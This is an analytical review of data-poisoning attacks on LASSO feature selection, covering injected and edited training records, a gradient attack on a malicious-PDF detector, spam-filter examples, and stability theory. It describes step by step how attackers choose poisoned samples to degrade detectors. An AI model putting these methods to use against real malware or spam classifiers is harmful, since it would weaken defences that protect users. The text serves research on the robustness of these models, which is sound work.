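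Near-duplicate features violate the assumption about overlap. In the first section's example, where the overlap is 0.9, the feature that LASSO leaves out starts at 0.9λ before any noise, far above the permitted λ/4.

An owner would also want to know whether the guarantee applies to their own data set. *Better Private Linear Regression Through* (2023) criticizes Smith and Thakurta's stability test for requiring the user to supply detailed facts about the optimal LASSO model, and calls this a significant practical obstacle. *Learning Sparse Support under Differential Privacy* (2026) builds on their test and computes a score from the data, based on the smallest margin by which the data satisfy any of the conditions that keep the selection stable. Replacing one record changes the score by at most 1, so a score above 10 would guarantee that replacing ten records cannot change the selected set.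 Even if an attacker had already replaced ten records, the owner could conclude from such a score that the original records would have led to the same selection. Near-duplicate features would probably keep the score low, because they leave one feature close to entering the model.

### Experiments with partial knowledge

Deng and colleagues also simulated attackers who could see only part of the training data, or all of it, varying the share from 0% to 100% in steps of five percentage points. Each attacker targeted the feature that appeared closest to entering the model, based on the rows she could see, or a random feature if she saw none. They then counted how many unit rows she had to inject to get that feature into the model fitted on all the data.

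The simulated data had 300 rows and 500,000 Gaussian features with a standard deviation of 1, and the counts of injected rows were averages over 30 random choices of the visible rows. An attacker who saw nothing needed significantly more rows than one who saw everything, and the number fell gradually as the attacker saw more. These settings allow a rough estimate of the effect's size. The formula for λ was 2σ√(n log d), which is about 125 if the noise has a standard deviation of 1. If the residuals are mostly noise, a random feature has an average correlation of zero with them and needs about 125 rows. An attacker who sees a fifth of the data needs about 90 rows, and one who sees half needs about 70. The largest of the 500,000 correlations is about 82, so an attacker who sees everything needs about 45.

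By this estimate, an attacker who sees all the data needs a little over a third as many injected rows. That is still a large number, since 45 rows would make up 13% of the enlarged training set and add only one irrelevant feature with a weight close to zero. The injected rows also look nothing like the genuine ones. The absolute values in a genuine row sum to about 400,000, so the owner could not limit every row to a sum of 1 without wiping out the data.

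None of the real datasets in the experiments came from security. SMK records the activity of 19,993 genes in 187 smokers, some with lung cancer, and TOX records the activity of 5,748 genes in 171 people, some with heart disease. Both gave results much like the simulated data, and even an attacker who saw half the rows could not identify the most unstable feature. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images in which each pixel is a feature, the number of injected rows needed fell faster as the attacker saw more of the data. Deng and colleagues attribute this to lower noise. When a pixel's correlation comes mostly from the digits themselves, a small sample is enough to show which pixels are close to entering the model.

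The penalty strengths limit how much the attacker's knowledge can matter. Deng and colleagues set λ so that LASSO would select at least ten features, which gave 9.35 for SMK, 17 for TOX and 1,000 for MNIST. With λ held at those values and the right sign, an attacker needs at most 10 unit rows to add any feature on SMK, 18 on TOX and 1,001 on MNIST. The wrong sign raises the SMK maximum only to 19. Ten rows would be about 5% of the enlarged SMK training set.

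### Keeping the training data secret

Deng and colleagues suggest that owners could use secrecy as a defence. If several organisations use cryptographic protocols to train a model together while each sees only its own data, a malicious participant knows little more than the data-oblivious attacker. Deng and colleagues argue that this is not "security through obscurity", the discredited practice of relying on a secret design, because the attacker may know the algorithm and the distribution. Only the random draw of the samples stays hidden, much as a cryptographic key does. Differential privacy, by contrast, protects even against an attacker who has seen the whole training set. Secrecy would also give companies a self-interested reason to protect people's data, because a leak would make their models easier to poison.

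The same paper also reports a gap for classification. When injected samples make up a share ε of the data, an attacker who sees the training set can raise the error of a simple two-feature classifier in proportion to ε, while one who doesn't see it can raise the error only in proportion to ε². But in that theorem the attacker without the data also doesn't know the true boundary between the two classes, so some of the gap may come from not knowing the distribution, which is much harder to keep secret than a particular sample.

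Secrecy seems to protect malware and spam detectors less than the theorem suggests. The theorem treats all irrelevant features alike, so knowing the distribution doesn't help an attacker predict which one will be unstable. But real features overlap, and anyone who knows that two keywords usually occur in the same files can guess that LASSO will select one and leave the other just below the threshold for selection. With λ = 20 and an overlap of 0.9, the feature left out starts at 18 and needs about three unit rows to enter the model, depending on the noise.

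A targeted attacker, who wants to add one particular feature, also has no use for the most unstable one. He needs to see the data only to work out how many rows to inject for his target. If he can't work that out, injecting more than 2λ rows guarantees success, as long as he knows λ.

Much of the data is not secret anyway, since spammers write most of the spam themselves and VirusTotal shares its files. Secrecy can still make an attacker inject more rows than necessary. In the example with λ = 20, an attacker who can't see the data would need 41 rows to be certain of adding the feature at 16, when 5 would have been enough, and the owner can more easily notice 41 identical records.

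## The 2015 experiment on detecting malicious PDF files

The unit rows described in the previous section add one chosen feature to the model and barely disturb the rest. Xiao and colleagues instead tried to damage the whole model as much as possible. Their attack adjusts every value in every injected record, using gradients to choose the direction of each change. They tested it on a detector of malicious PDF files.

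PDF files suit malware authors because the format allows them to embed JavaScript, Flash and executable code. Keywords in the file give the type of each embedded item, and its content follows in a data stream. The detector counts how often each keyword occurs and does not analyze the content.

### The files and the features

Xiao and colleagues took 5,993 malicious files from the Contagio malware collection and 5,951 harmless ones from the web. They drew their keywords from the 1,000 earliest files, which gave 114 features. They randomly selected five training sets of 300 files and five test sets of 5,000 from the remaining 10,944, and averaged the results over the five runs. They selected another five sets of 300 as surrogate data.

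Xiao and colleagues capped each keyword count at 20 and divided it by 20, so every feature lies between 0 and 1 and, below the cap, one more keyword adds 0.05. The cap did not reduce the detector's accuracy on clean data. For LASSO, ridge and the elastic net (with ρ = 0.5), they searched the whole range of penalty strengths and kept the best value. The attacker then added up to 75 samples to the 300 clean ones. In the enlarged training set, 75 injected samples make up 20% of the data, and 15 make up 4.8%.

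### How the attack moves an injected sample

The attacker starts with a set of samples whose labels stay fixed, and changes their feature values as follows:

1. Refit the model on the clean data and all the injected samples.
2. Pick one injected sample and work out how the fitted weights would change if its values changed slightly.
3. From this, compute the gradient of the attacker's score, and add the gradient to the sample's values.
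4. Move any value that has left the range from 0 to 1 back to the nearest end of it.
5. Try the full step, then smaller and smaller fractions of it, until the score improves enough.
6. Go on to the next sample, and keep cycling through them all until the score stops changing.

Xiao and colleagues revise each sample many times after adding it, so they can adjust the samples to one another. Each refit starts from the previous solution, which saves time.

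If the attacker has the real training set, her score (squared error on the clean data plus the penalty) is what the learner would minimise without an attack. The clean weights therefore have the lowest possible score, so the gradient is zero as long as the injected samples leave the model unchanged. The attacker has to start from samples that already have some influence.

Step 2 uses the optimality conditions, which keep every selected feature's correlation at exactly +λ or −λ. Leave out the constant term and use the scale of the earlier sections. Let the injected sample have values x, label y_c and residual r_c = y_c − x·w. Differentiating the conditions with respect to its value for feature k gives

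G · (rate of change of w) = r_c e_k − w_k x

G holds the inner products of the selected columns, and e_k is a vector with 1 in position k and 0 elsewhere. The term r_c e_k appears because a larger value gives the sample more influence on weight k, and −w_k x appears because changing the value also changes the model's prediction for the sample. Ridge regression adds λ to the diagonal of G, and the elastic net adds λ(1 − ρ).

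In an example with one feature, the clean data have x·x = 10 and x·y = 8, and λ = 2, so the clean weight is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The attacker injects a sample with the value 0.5 and the label −1, which lowers the weight to 5.5/10.25 = 0.537. The formula gives a rate of −0.150, so raising the value to 0.6 should lower the weight to 0.522, and refitting gives 0.521. On this scale the score exceeds its clean value by 5(w − 0.6)², which grows from 0.020 to 0.031 when the sample's value goes from 0.5 to 0.6. This excess keeps growing as the sample's value rises, so the attack raises that value to its limit of 1.

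Keyword counts are whole numbers, but a gradient step will usually produce fractional ones. Xiao and colleagues suggest using the gradient only as a guide in such cases. The attacker picks the features with the largest gradients, changes them one at a time in the direction the gradient indicates, and keeps the change that raises the score most. The researchers do not say whether they did this for the PDF files or allowed fractional counts.

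The score measures squared error rather than wrong decisions, which are what the owner of a detector cares about. In a two-feature LASSO example, Xiao and colleagues show an injected sample moving to a maximum of the score that is also a maximum of the classification error. In general, the two maxima need not coincide.

### Two problems with the printed derivation

Step 5 contains what appears to be a sign error. As printed, the algorithm accepts a step only if

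W(new) ≤ W(old) − ση‖d‖²

where W is the score, d the direction of the step, η the fraction of it and σ a small positive constant. This is the usual test for minimising a function. But the attack adds the gradient, so a small step raises W and fails the test. In the one-feature example, the printed test would reject the move from 0.5 to 0.6 because it helps the attacker. The condition should be W(new) ≥ W(old) + ση‖d‖². The program behind the experiment presumably had the right sign, since the detector's error rose far more than under a random attack.

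The other problem occurs only with penalties that include an absolute-value term. If the same example has k injected samples, all with the value 1 and the label −1, the weight is (6 − k)/(10 + k), which is 0.067 for five samples and zero for six. The weight then stays at zero up to ten samples, because the feature's correlation, 8 − k, remains within λ = 2 of zero. With eleven, it turns negative. The formula for the rate of change is wrong throughout this flat stretch because it assumes that the correlation stays at exactly λ.

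Xiao and colleagues print a system of equations that includes every feature, so for LASSO it treats unselected features as if they were in the model. With seven injected samples, the printed system gives a rate of change of −1/17 for a weight as one sample's value changes, although the weight stays the same. The system's matrix also has no inverse if a keyword occurs in neither the 300 files nor the injected samples, because that keyword's column is all zeros.

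The obvious correction is to include only the selected features, but this would limit the attack. Changing an injected sample's value for an unselected feature does not affect the fit until that feature crosses the entry condition, so the exact gradient for that value is zero. An attack that followed this gradient would never raise the count of a keyword that LASSO had left out, and could bring in new features only indirectly, by changing the values of selected ones. The printed version gives a direction for unselected features, so the error may have helped the attack to change the selection.

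*Optimistic Bilevel Optimization with Composite Lower-Level Problem* (2026) treats such kinks more carefully. Its method computes gradients at several random points near the current one, which almost surely avoids the kinks, and combines them into a single direction. Under certain conditions, it converges to a stationary point, where no small move improves the objective to first order. But every point on a flat stretch is stationary, so even a correct solver may stop there when a larger move would do more damage.

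### Measuring the change in the selected features

To compare selections with and without poisoning, Xiao and colleagues used a stability index that Kuncheva introduced in 2007. For two sets of k features each, out of d, with r features in common, it is

I = (rd − k²) / (k(d − k))

Two random sets share k²/d features on average. The index is the number shared beyond that average, divided by the largest number that could be. With d = 114 and k = 30, random sets share 7.9 features on average, and the index takes these values:

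| Features in common, out of 30 | Stability index |
|---|---|
| 30 | 1 |
| 20 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 0.00 |
| 0 | −0.36 |

If two sets share 20 features, the index is (20 × 114 − 900)/(30 × 84) = 1,380/2,520. Xiao and colleagues give its range as −1 to 1, but it reaches −1 only if each set contains half of all the features and the two sets share none. A single comparison can come out about 0.1 above or below zero by chance, because two random sets of 30 features often share as few as six or as many as ten.

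They ranked the features by absolute weight and compared the top 30 and, separately, the top 50. This compares the same number of features for all three methods, but it can mislead if LASSO keeps fewer than 30, because features with zero weight then fill the remaining places. Suppose LASSO selects the same 20 features before and after an attack, and the software fills the other ten places at random. The two lists will share about 21 features and the index will be 0.60, even though the selected set has not changed.

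### What the attack achieved

LASSO's classification error rose from about 2% without poisoning to about 20% when injected samples made up 20% of the training data. In a test set of 5,000 files, that is about 1,000 wrong decisions instead of about 100. The elastic net and ridge did slightly better. The poisoned detectors still worked to some extent, since giving every file the same label would be wrong about half the time. Xiao and colleagues do not report missed malware and false alarms separately, though the difference would matter to a detector's owner.

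The selected features changed much sooner. The stability index fell quickly to about zero for LASSO and the elastic net, and for LASSO this took less than 5% poisoning, or at most 15 injected files. Ridge was more stable, and Xiao and colleagues suggest this is because it spreads its weights over more features.

The previous section's arithmetic suggests why so few files are enough. Xiao and colleagues used an averaged penalty of 0.01 in their two-feature illustration, which corresponds to λ = 3 with 300 samples. If the penalty in the PDF experiment was similar, about seven unit rows would bring any chosen keyword into the model. An attacker with 15 files has about twice that many, and each file can raise many keywords at once.

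An index of zero means that the poisoned selection overlaps with the clean one no more than a random selection would. Xiao and colleagues conclude that the attacker can "almost arbitrarily control feature selection", but this claims more than the experiment showed, because their attacker tried to increase error and never tried to get particular features selected. The poisoned selections also may not have been random. If the attack pushed LASSO towards the same wrong keywords in every run, the index would still be close to zero. Comparing the poisoned selections with one another would have shown whether this happened.

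A low index does not necessarily mean a bad detector, because the index falls even when LASSO replaces a keyword with a near-duplicate and the detector may classify files as well as before. The reported tenfold increase in error required 20% poisoning, about five times as many injected files as were needed to disrupt LASSO's selection.

The index also needs a baseline. Xiao and colleagues say they averaged the index over all pairwise combinations of clean and poisoned selections. If this includes pairs from different training sets, the index will be below 1 even without an attack, because two samples of 300 files rarely lead to the same 30 top features. The damage is then the drop from that starting value. They plot the index at each level of poisoning but do not state its starting value in the text.

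For comparison, the experiment included a random attack that copies files from the training set and flips their labels. It increased the error much less than the gradient attack did, so the choice of feature values matters. The paper reports only the error for this attack, not the stability index, so it is unclear how much of the change in selection required a careful search and how much would have followed from any 15 mislabelled files.

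### Why surrogate data worked

Xiao and colleagues found that an attacker with only surrogate data did about as much damage as one with the real training set, with no substantial difference in either the error or the selected features. Deng and colleagues show in Theorem 3.1 that seeing the data can help an attacker greatly, but their result concerns a very different situation.

The attacker in the theorem has to find one nearly selected feature among a huge number of irrelevant ones. The PDF experiment has only 114 features, and any change that increases the error is enough. The attacker also has up to 75 samples, and seeing the data matters less as the number of samples grows.

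The data also differ from those in the theorem. The theorem's irrelevant features are pure noise, so a second sample from the same distribution can't be used to tell which of them are close to entering the model in the first. Many PDF keywords do differ between malicious and harmless files, and a second sample shows the same differences. For a keyword with a standard deviation of 0.3 and an ordinary correlation of 0.5 with the label, the product x_j·y is about 45 in a set of 300 files and varies by only about 5 from one set to the next. An attack that works against one set will therefore usually work against another, much as in Deng and colleagues' test on handwritten digits.

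The surrogate data in this experiment were also close to ideal, because they were drawn at random from the same collection as the training data. A real attacker would have to gather files from elsewhere and might get a different mixture, which can matter as much as it did when Thomas moved models between email and Twitter. The result shows that an attacker who knows the features and the algorithm does not need the exact training files, but it does not show how well the attack works with files from a different source.

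### Larger training sets and real files

Three hundred files are very few for a commercial detector, and Xiao and colleagues list the ratio of training samples to features as a question for further work. A larger training set would not necessarily make it harder to add a feature to the model. In the theory of the previous section, λ grows with the square root of the number of samples. With 30,000 files instead of 300, λ would rise from 3 to 30, and about 61 unit rows, or 0.2% of the data, would be enough to add any feature. But the feature would have a tiny weight and would rank far below the top 30. To give it a large weight, the attacker has to supply a substantial share of the data, however large the training set is. With larger training sets, the 5% figure might therefore be more accurate for rankings by weight than for the list of features with non-zero weights, where a smaller share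 could be enough.

A larger training set would also make the clean selection more stable, so the index would start closer to 1. The experiment doesn't show whether the index would still fall to zero with 5% poisoning.

The attack produces a list of 114 keyword counts, and the attacker would still have to build a PDF file with those counts. Xiao and colleagues do not report testing this. Adding keywords is probably easy, and the cap helps the attacker because 20 and 500 occurrences give the same feature value. Removing keywords is harder if the file needs them to open. The search also treats the counts as independent, but some keywords normally occur together in real files. However, as the VirusTotal case showed, an injected file does not have to work as malware.

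The label may be the bigger obstacle for the attacker. A sample does the most damage when its label contradicts its features, for example when a file full of keywords typical of malware is labeled harmless. But these are also the files to which an anti-virus program is most likely to give the label the attacker doesn't want. In the experiment, the attacker could set the label.

Ignoring these constraints can only overstate the damage that a real attacker's best attack could do. But the search may miss the best attack, which would understate that damage. The highest error that real files could cause may therefore be above or below the reported 20%.

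### What later solvers add

The owner in the 2015 experiment chose λ on clean data and kept it fixed. In *Hyperparameter Learning under Data Poisoning*, Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2023) argue that keeping λ fixed gives an "overly pessimistic" picture. In their version, the ower has a small set of trusted samples, which the attacker can see but not alter, and adjusts λ to minimize the error on them. The attacker chooses the injected samples to maximize the same error. The algorithm therefore updates λ by gradient descent and the injected samples by gradient ascent at the same time.

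They also compute the gradient differently. They train the model for a fixed number of steps, such as 140 for images of digits, and then work backwards through those steps to see how each injected value affected the result, instead of solving equations at the optimum. The model does not have to reach its optimum, so the method also works for neural networks.

Carnerero-Cano and colleagues tested logistic regression with the LASSO and ridge penalties on three tasks, including telling images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 8. Each training set had 5,000 images, of which the attacker replaced up to 35%. The error rose steeply when the model's owner had chosen λ on clean data, but only moderately when the owner kept adjusting λ on trusted data. With these adjustments, λ grew with the amount of poisoning before levelling off. This fits the entry condition, since an attacker needs more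 samples to bring in a feature when λ is larger.

However, Kuncheva's index still fell as poisoning increased, even when the owner adjusted λ. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues point out that choosing λ to reduce error made the selected features somewhat less stable. Their work is therefore good evidence that Xiao and colleagues overstated the increase in error for an owner with trusted data, but much weaker evidence that they overstated the change in selected features. The two experiments are not directly comparable, since one used images and the other PDF files. An owner without trusted data would not get the same protection from ordinary cross-validation, which tests the model on parts of the same poisoned training set.

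Later attacks still use gradient search. The attack in *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (2026) starts from copies of training samples, moves a whole batch of them along the gradient and pulls them back into the permitted range, much as the 2015 attack did. Other researchers have tried to find provably optimal attacks. *Generating Poisoning Attacks against Ridge Regression Models with Categorical Features* (2025) treats categories as yes-or-no choices, which avoids fractional values that no real record could have. The same idea could in principle handle whole-number keyword counts. But according to *A Convex-Analytic Reformulation for Poisoning Attacks on Logistic Regression* (Moreira Costa, Pinheiro and Schmidt, 2026), this approach found provably optimal attacks only for toy examples.

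Moreira Costa and colleagues study logistic regression with a ridge penalty. Like Xiao and colleagues, they replace the learner's problem with its optimality conditions. They then rewrite these conditions so that only products of two unknowns remain difficult. A solver can put simple bounds on these products, split the range of the unknowns into smaller pieces and tighten the bounds on each piece. This gives both an attack and an upper limit on what any attack could achieve.

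One of their eight data sets is Spambase, a collection of 4,601 emails with 57 features. They trained on about 1,380 of the emails and injected 69 samples (5% as many). A fast local search, which doesn't guarantee the best attack, reduced accuracy on the test emails by 26 percentage points. Injecting four times as many samples hardly reduced it further. The attacker tries to raise the logistic loss on the clean training emails, which reached about 0.66 per email with 69 samples. A model that gave every email a 50% chance of being spam would have a loss of 0.69, so the attack had made the filter's probabilities almost useless. The effect varied widely between data sets. At the same 5%, accuracy fell by only 1.4 points on a set of breast cancer biopsies.

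Moreira Costa and colleagues tried 128 times to prove an attack optimal, but no attempt succeeded within the one-hour limit. For Spambase with 69 samples, the upper bound on the loss was only about 6% above the loss from the best attack they found, so a better search could not have raised the loss much. For the biopsies, the gap was 62%. The researchers note that the true limit for a real attacker may be lower because this experiment, like the PDF one, allowed feature values that might not be possible in real records.

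Moreira Costa and colleagues did not test a spam filter with a LASSO penalty, so the Spambase result does not show how one would fare. Their ridge model gives weight to nearly every feature, and they did not measure changes in the ranking. They expect that the method may extend to other models with convex losses. With a LASSO penalty, the solver would also have to determine which features to include, and 57 features allow about 10¹⁷ selections. An upper bound of this kind for LASSO would show how close the 2015 attack came to the worst case.

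## Changing existing records to promote or suppress chosen features

An attacker who can edit existing training data, not just add to it, can target particular features. She might want a malware detector to ignore a keyword that identifies her files as malicious, or to rely on one that she can freely add or remove. This is a targeted integrity attack, whereas Xiao and colleagues only tried to raise the error in their injection attack on PDF files. Li and colleagues designed a targeted attack of this kind on LASSO. The conference version is Li, Lai and Cui (2020), *On the Adversarial Robustness of Feature Selection Using LASSO*.

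### The attacker's objective and budget

The attacker sees the whole dataset and sorts the features into three groups: S to suppress, E to promote and U to leave alone. She then edits the data to minimise

½ Σ_S s_j w_j² − ½ Σ_E e_j w_j² + ½ Σ_U μ_j (w_j − w_j⁰)²

where w_j is the weight that LASSO gives feature j after the edits and w_j⁰ is its weight before them. The positive numbers s_j, e_j and μ_j set how much she cares about each feature. The last term is there for concealment.

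The attacker's budget limits the total change to the responses (the labels, which here can be any number) and, separately, the total change to the feature values. She can measure the total as the sum of the absolute changes (ℓ₁), the square root of the sum of their squares (ℓ₂), or the largest single change (ℓ∞). This choice can greatly affect which records she alters and by how much, as Mei and Zhu (2015) showed for ordinary least squares in *Using Machine Teaching to Identify Optimal Training-Set Attacks on Machine Learners*. In their data, the number of days that Lake Mendota in Wisconsin was frozen each year fell by about 0.1 days a year from 1900 to 2000. To hide this trend with the smallest ℓ₂ change, the attacker alters the figures for nearly every year, by about five days at either end of the century and less towards the middle. With the smallest ℓ₁ change, she alters only the last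 year's figure, but by roughly 170 days, which anyone who looked at the data would notice.

### Getting a gradient where LASSO has none

Mei and Zhu find their edits by differentiating the learner's optimality conditions, which requires those conditions to be smooth. LASSO's conditions are not smooth because |w_j| has a kink at zero. If the attacker holds the selected set fixed, as in the corrected version of the PDF attack, the derivatives don't show her how to get a new feature selected.

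Li and colleagues get round the kink in two steps. They first give each weight a ceiling u_j and minimise

½‖y − Xw‖² + λ Σ u_j, subject to −u_j ≤ w_j ≤ u_j

This has the same solution as LASSO, because a ceiling higher than |w_j| only adds to the penalty. They then replace the constraints with a logarithmic barrier, which adds −(1/t) log(u_j² − w_j²) to the objective for each feature. The barrier grows without limit as a weight approaches its ceiling, and a larger t makes it matter less everywhere else. Setting the derivatives to zero and eliminating u_j gives

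w_j = 2c_j / (t(λ² − c_j²))

where c_j is the feature's correlation with the final residuals. The weight is now a smooth function of the correlation. When t is large, it stays close to zero until the correlation almost reaches λ, so the formula is a softened version of the entry condition.

The third feature in the first section's example had a correlation of 1.9 with the labels, just short of λ = 2. With the barrier it behaves as follows:

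| t | Weight | Rise in weight per unit of correlation with y |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.060 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 0.0089 | 0.078 |
| 10,000 | 0.00096 | 0.0097 |
| Exact LASSO | 0 | 0 |

A small t gives the attacker a clear direction but a poor copy of LASSO, and a large t does the opposite.

For a change in the value of feature j in record i, differentiating the new conditions gives

(G + P) · (rate of change of w) = r_i e_j − w_j x_i

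The right-hand side is the same as in the PDF attack. For a change in the record's response, it is x_i. G now holds the inner products of all the columns, selected or not, and P is a diagonal matrix with entries 2/(t(u_j² + w_j²)), which act like a separate ridge penalty for each feature. At t = 1,000, the entry is about 12 for the feature at 1.9 and about 0.004 for the one at 2.5, which LASSO selects. The coefficients of selected features can therefore change almost freely, while those of unselected features can change only a little. P also guarantees that the equations have a solution when there are more features than samples, which G alone does not.

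The attacker then follows the gradient much as in the PDF attack, but after each step she moves the data back to the nearest point within her budget.

A remaining weakness is that the objective rewards the square of a promoted weight, which is nearly flat around zero. At t = 1,000, the reward for raising the third feature's correlation starts at 0.0089 × 0.078, or about 0.0007 per unit, compared with about 0.5 for the feature that LASSO already selects with a weight of 0.5. The attack may therefore be slow to bring in a new feature, or may favour features already selected. Rewarding the weight itself would avoid this. Li, Lai and Cui (2020) do so for ordinary least squares in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, where they compute the highest and lowest values that a weight can reach and take whichever suits the attacker. They find the best possible attack exactly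 for a single added record, whereas the LASSO attack has no such guarantee.

### The test on synthetic data

Li and colleagues first tested the attack on 30 samples with 50 standard normal features. Ten features were relevant, the noise had a variance of 0.1, and λ was 1 on the scale used here. They picked one feature at random to promote and another to suppress, and gave the other 48 a weight of μ = 5 to limit changes in their coefficients. The attack changed only the responses, within an ℓ₂ budget of 5. Both targets moved as intended, and the other coefficients hardly changed.

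They then varied what the attacker could change and how they measured the budget, which stayed at 5. Only the promoted feature can make the objective negative, so each negative value also gives a minimum for that feature's weight after the attack:

| What the attacker changes | Measure | Objective | Promoted weight, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses | ℓ₁ | 0.0095 | – |
| Responses | ℓ₂ | −0.42 | 0.92 |
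| Responses | ℓ∞ | −2.88 | 2.40 |
| Features | ℓ₁ | −0.097 | 0.44 |
| Both, with a budget of 5 each | ℓ₁ | −0.229 | 0.68 |

The changes Li and colleagues tested are not small, although they conclude that small changes to the data can greatly change which features are selected. With ten relevant features, a typical response has a magnitude of about 3, so an ℓ∞ budget of 5 lets the attacker replace every response with almost any value. The ℓ₂ budget is about 30% of the typical length of the whole response vector. Editing the responses achieved very little under the ℓ₁ budget, the tightest of the three.

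Editing feature values worked better than editing responses when the changes had the same ℓ₁ norm. The equation above suggests why. Changing a response shifts the correlations of all 50 features in proportion to their values in that record, whereas changing one value of an unselected feature shifts only that feature's correlation, because the model does not use the feature and so its predictions stay the same. But this was one random dataset with one random pair of targets, so the size of the difference means little.

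### Gasoline spectra

The second dataset gives the spectral intensity at 401 wavelengths and the octane rating for each of 60 gasoline samples. Intensities at neighbouring wavelengths are highly correlated, so LASSO can easily swap one wavelength for another. Li and colleagues trained on 48 of the samples (80%) and tested on the other 12. They chose λ by cross-validation, which gave 0.25 on the scale used here.

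The attacker had a budget of 5 for the octane ratings and another 5 for the spectra. She tried to suppress wavelengths 154 and 163, which were important in the clean model, and to keep 232 and 369 unchanged. The attack succeeded on all four, and LASSO also selected two wavelengths it had not used before. On the test samples, the share of the variation in octane that the model explains (R²) fell from 0.979 to 0.694, although the attacker's objective contains no term for prediction error.

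The suppression is good evidence of control, because the attacker named the two wavelengths in advance. The promotion is weaker evidence, because she put all 397 remaining wavelengths in the group to promote, so selecting any of them would have counted as a success. The R² figures also come from only 12 samples.

### Hiding the direction of a signal

Li and colleagues extend the method to group LASSO, which selects or drops features in groups. Its penalty is λ times the sum of the lengths ‖w_g‖₂ of the groups' weight vectors, which normally makes the weights in each group all zero or all nonzero. The barrier still works if each group has a single upper bound on the length of its weight vector.

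They apply it to finding where a radio or sound signal comes from. An array of sensors records the signal, and the learner divides the possible directions into a grid. Each direction would produce a known pattern of readings across the sensors, and these patterns serve as the features. Few directions contain a source, so a sparse fit to the readings picks out the likely ones. The features come in groups because each direction needs more than one weight, for instance when the signal's strength and timing both matter.

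The attacker alters only the sensor readings, because the array's layout determines the patterns. She may change each reading by up to 1.5, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. This limit is large enough that, if the true signal had a strength of 1 at each sensor, she could cancel it completely and add a false signal half as strong from any direction, without using gradients. The experiment shows that the method extends to grouped features, but it gives little evidence of how small an attack could still mislead the array.

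### Making a spam filter ignore a word

None of Li and colleagues' experiments uses malware or spam. Mei and Zhu do attack a spam filter, using the Spambase emails, but the filter uses logistic regression with a ridge penalty rather than LASSO. Their hypothetical attacker wants the filter to ignore the word "credit", a useful sign of spam, while keeping its other weights nearly unchanged.

Mei and Zhu's attack suppresses a word as a feature by making it less frequent in spam and more frequent in legitimate email. The word still occurs in both classes but no longer separates them. On their measure of effort, which is based on the squared changes to the data, the attack scores 232, compared with 390 for getting the same result by deleting the word from every email in the training set.

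An attacker should need less editing to suppress a word with LASSO than with ridge. LASSO gives a feature a weight of zero whenever its correlation with the residuals of the other features' fit is between −λ and λ, while ridge does so only if that correlation is exactly zero. However, LASSO may then select a near-duplicate of the word, which the attacker would have to suppress as well.

### When LASSO withstands altered records

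*A Theoretical Study of The Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression* (Maurya and Honorio, 2022) proves that LASSO can still select the right features when an attacker alters the feature values in every record. The changes must be bounded and average zero, and they may depend on the record's own values but not on those of other records. With enough samples and a suitable λ, LASSO then rejects every irrelevant feature with high probability. It also finds all the relevant ones if their weights are large enough. For k relevant features among p, the number of samples needed grows in proportion to k² log p, compared with k log p without tampering.

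The minimum weight that the theorem requires depends on b, the largest covariance between any recorded feature and the change that the edits make to the true model's predictions. If b is zero, more data lets LASSO detect ever smaller weights. Otherwise, the minimum weight is proportional to b, and no amount of data lowers it. For example, if the attacker swaps the values of a relevant and an irrelevant feature in every record, LASSO will select the wrong feature however many records there are, even though each edit depends only on its own record. In the published version of *A Theoretical Study of the Effects of Adversarial Attacks on Sparse Regression*, Maurya and Honorio (2024) describe this dependence between the edits and the clean data as critical to whether LASSO or the attacker succeeds.

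Maurya and Honorio also altered all 276 features of a dataset of 52,397 blog posts. The features LASSO then selected matched those it had selected on the clean data with an F1-score of 0.94, where 1 is a perfect match. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' results, because their attacker sees all the records, coordinates her edits across them, and has only 30 or 48 records to overcome.

### Who could edit the records

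Unlike injection, editing existing records does not enlarge the training set, so an owner who counts records will see nothing unusual and an averaged penalty does not rise. In the unit-row example, a feature with a correlation of 16 needed five injected rows to enter the model at λ = 20. Editing five records can have the same effect. If five malicious files lack the keyword and have residuals of 0.9, writing the keyword into their records adds 4.5 to the correlation, which brings it to 20.5 and the feature into the model.

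Changing existing records requires far more access than adding new ones, though. Someone who emails a spam trap or uploads a file can add records but cannot change anyone else's. To do that, an attacker would have to break into the owner's training database, or work for the owner or a data supplier. In systems that learn from physical measurements, compromising a sensor would let the attacker control that sensor's readings but not see the whole dataset. The spammers who reported their messages to Gmail as not spam changed the labels of existing records, but they could not edit the features or see the rest of the data.

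The budgets would also have to change for a detector. Li and colleagues let responses take any value, but a detector's labels are +1 or −1. Flipping a label changes it by 2, so an ℓ₁ budget of 5 would allow only two flips. Keyword counts must also stay whole numbers. An intruder who can rewrite the training database may also be able to replace the trained model. She would then have little reason to poison the data, unless the owner checks the model more carefully than the records.

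## Whether sparsity itself is the weakness

In the PDF experiment, ridge regression's ranking of the features held up better than LASSO's. This suggests that sparsity itself, which means setting most weights to exactly zero, makes selection fragile. *Sparse Algorithms Are Not Stable* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2012) supports this by proving that no algorithm can be both sparse and stable. But an earlier paper by the same researchers, *Robust Regression and Lasso* (2008), shows that LASSO also offers protection, because it gives the same answer as a regression designed to withstand the worst bounded disturbance of every feature.

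### The stability theorem

An algorithm has a uniform stability bound β if removing one training sample never changes the loss on any item by more than β:

|loss(model trained on S, z) − loss(model trained on S without sample i, z)| ≤ β

This has to hold for every training set S, every sample i in it and every possible new item z. For ridge regression, β shrinks in proportion to 1/n, so a single record matters less as the training set grows. For LASSO, β does not shrink. Xu and colleagues prove that it is at least the worst error that LASSO, given half as many features, could make on an item labelled zero. The number is halved because the proof duplicates every feature.

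An example with one feature shows how the proof works. The feature used earlier, with x·x = 10 and x·y = 8, has a LASSO weight of 0.6 when λ = 2. If we add an exact copy of it, the predictions depend only on the sum of the two weights, and so does the penalty as long as neither weight is negative. Every way of dividing 0.6 between the copies is therefore optimal. Suppose we then add a record with the label 0, the value 0 for the first copy and the value 1 for the second. Any weight on the second copy would cause an error on this record, so the only optimal solution puts the whole 0.6 on the first. If the record is removed, a solver may put the whole 0.6 on the second copy, which changes the prediction for a new item with the values 0 and 1 from 0 to 0.6.

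Making the data set ten times as large, with λ raised to match, does not help LASSO, but it does help the other two methods:

| Method | Weight of second copy | After adding the record | The same, with ten times the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| LASSO | anything from 0 to 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Elastic net, ρ = 0.5 | 0.333 | 0.219 | 0.317 |
| Ridge | 0.364 | 0.286 | 0.354 |

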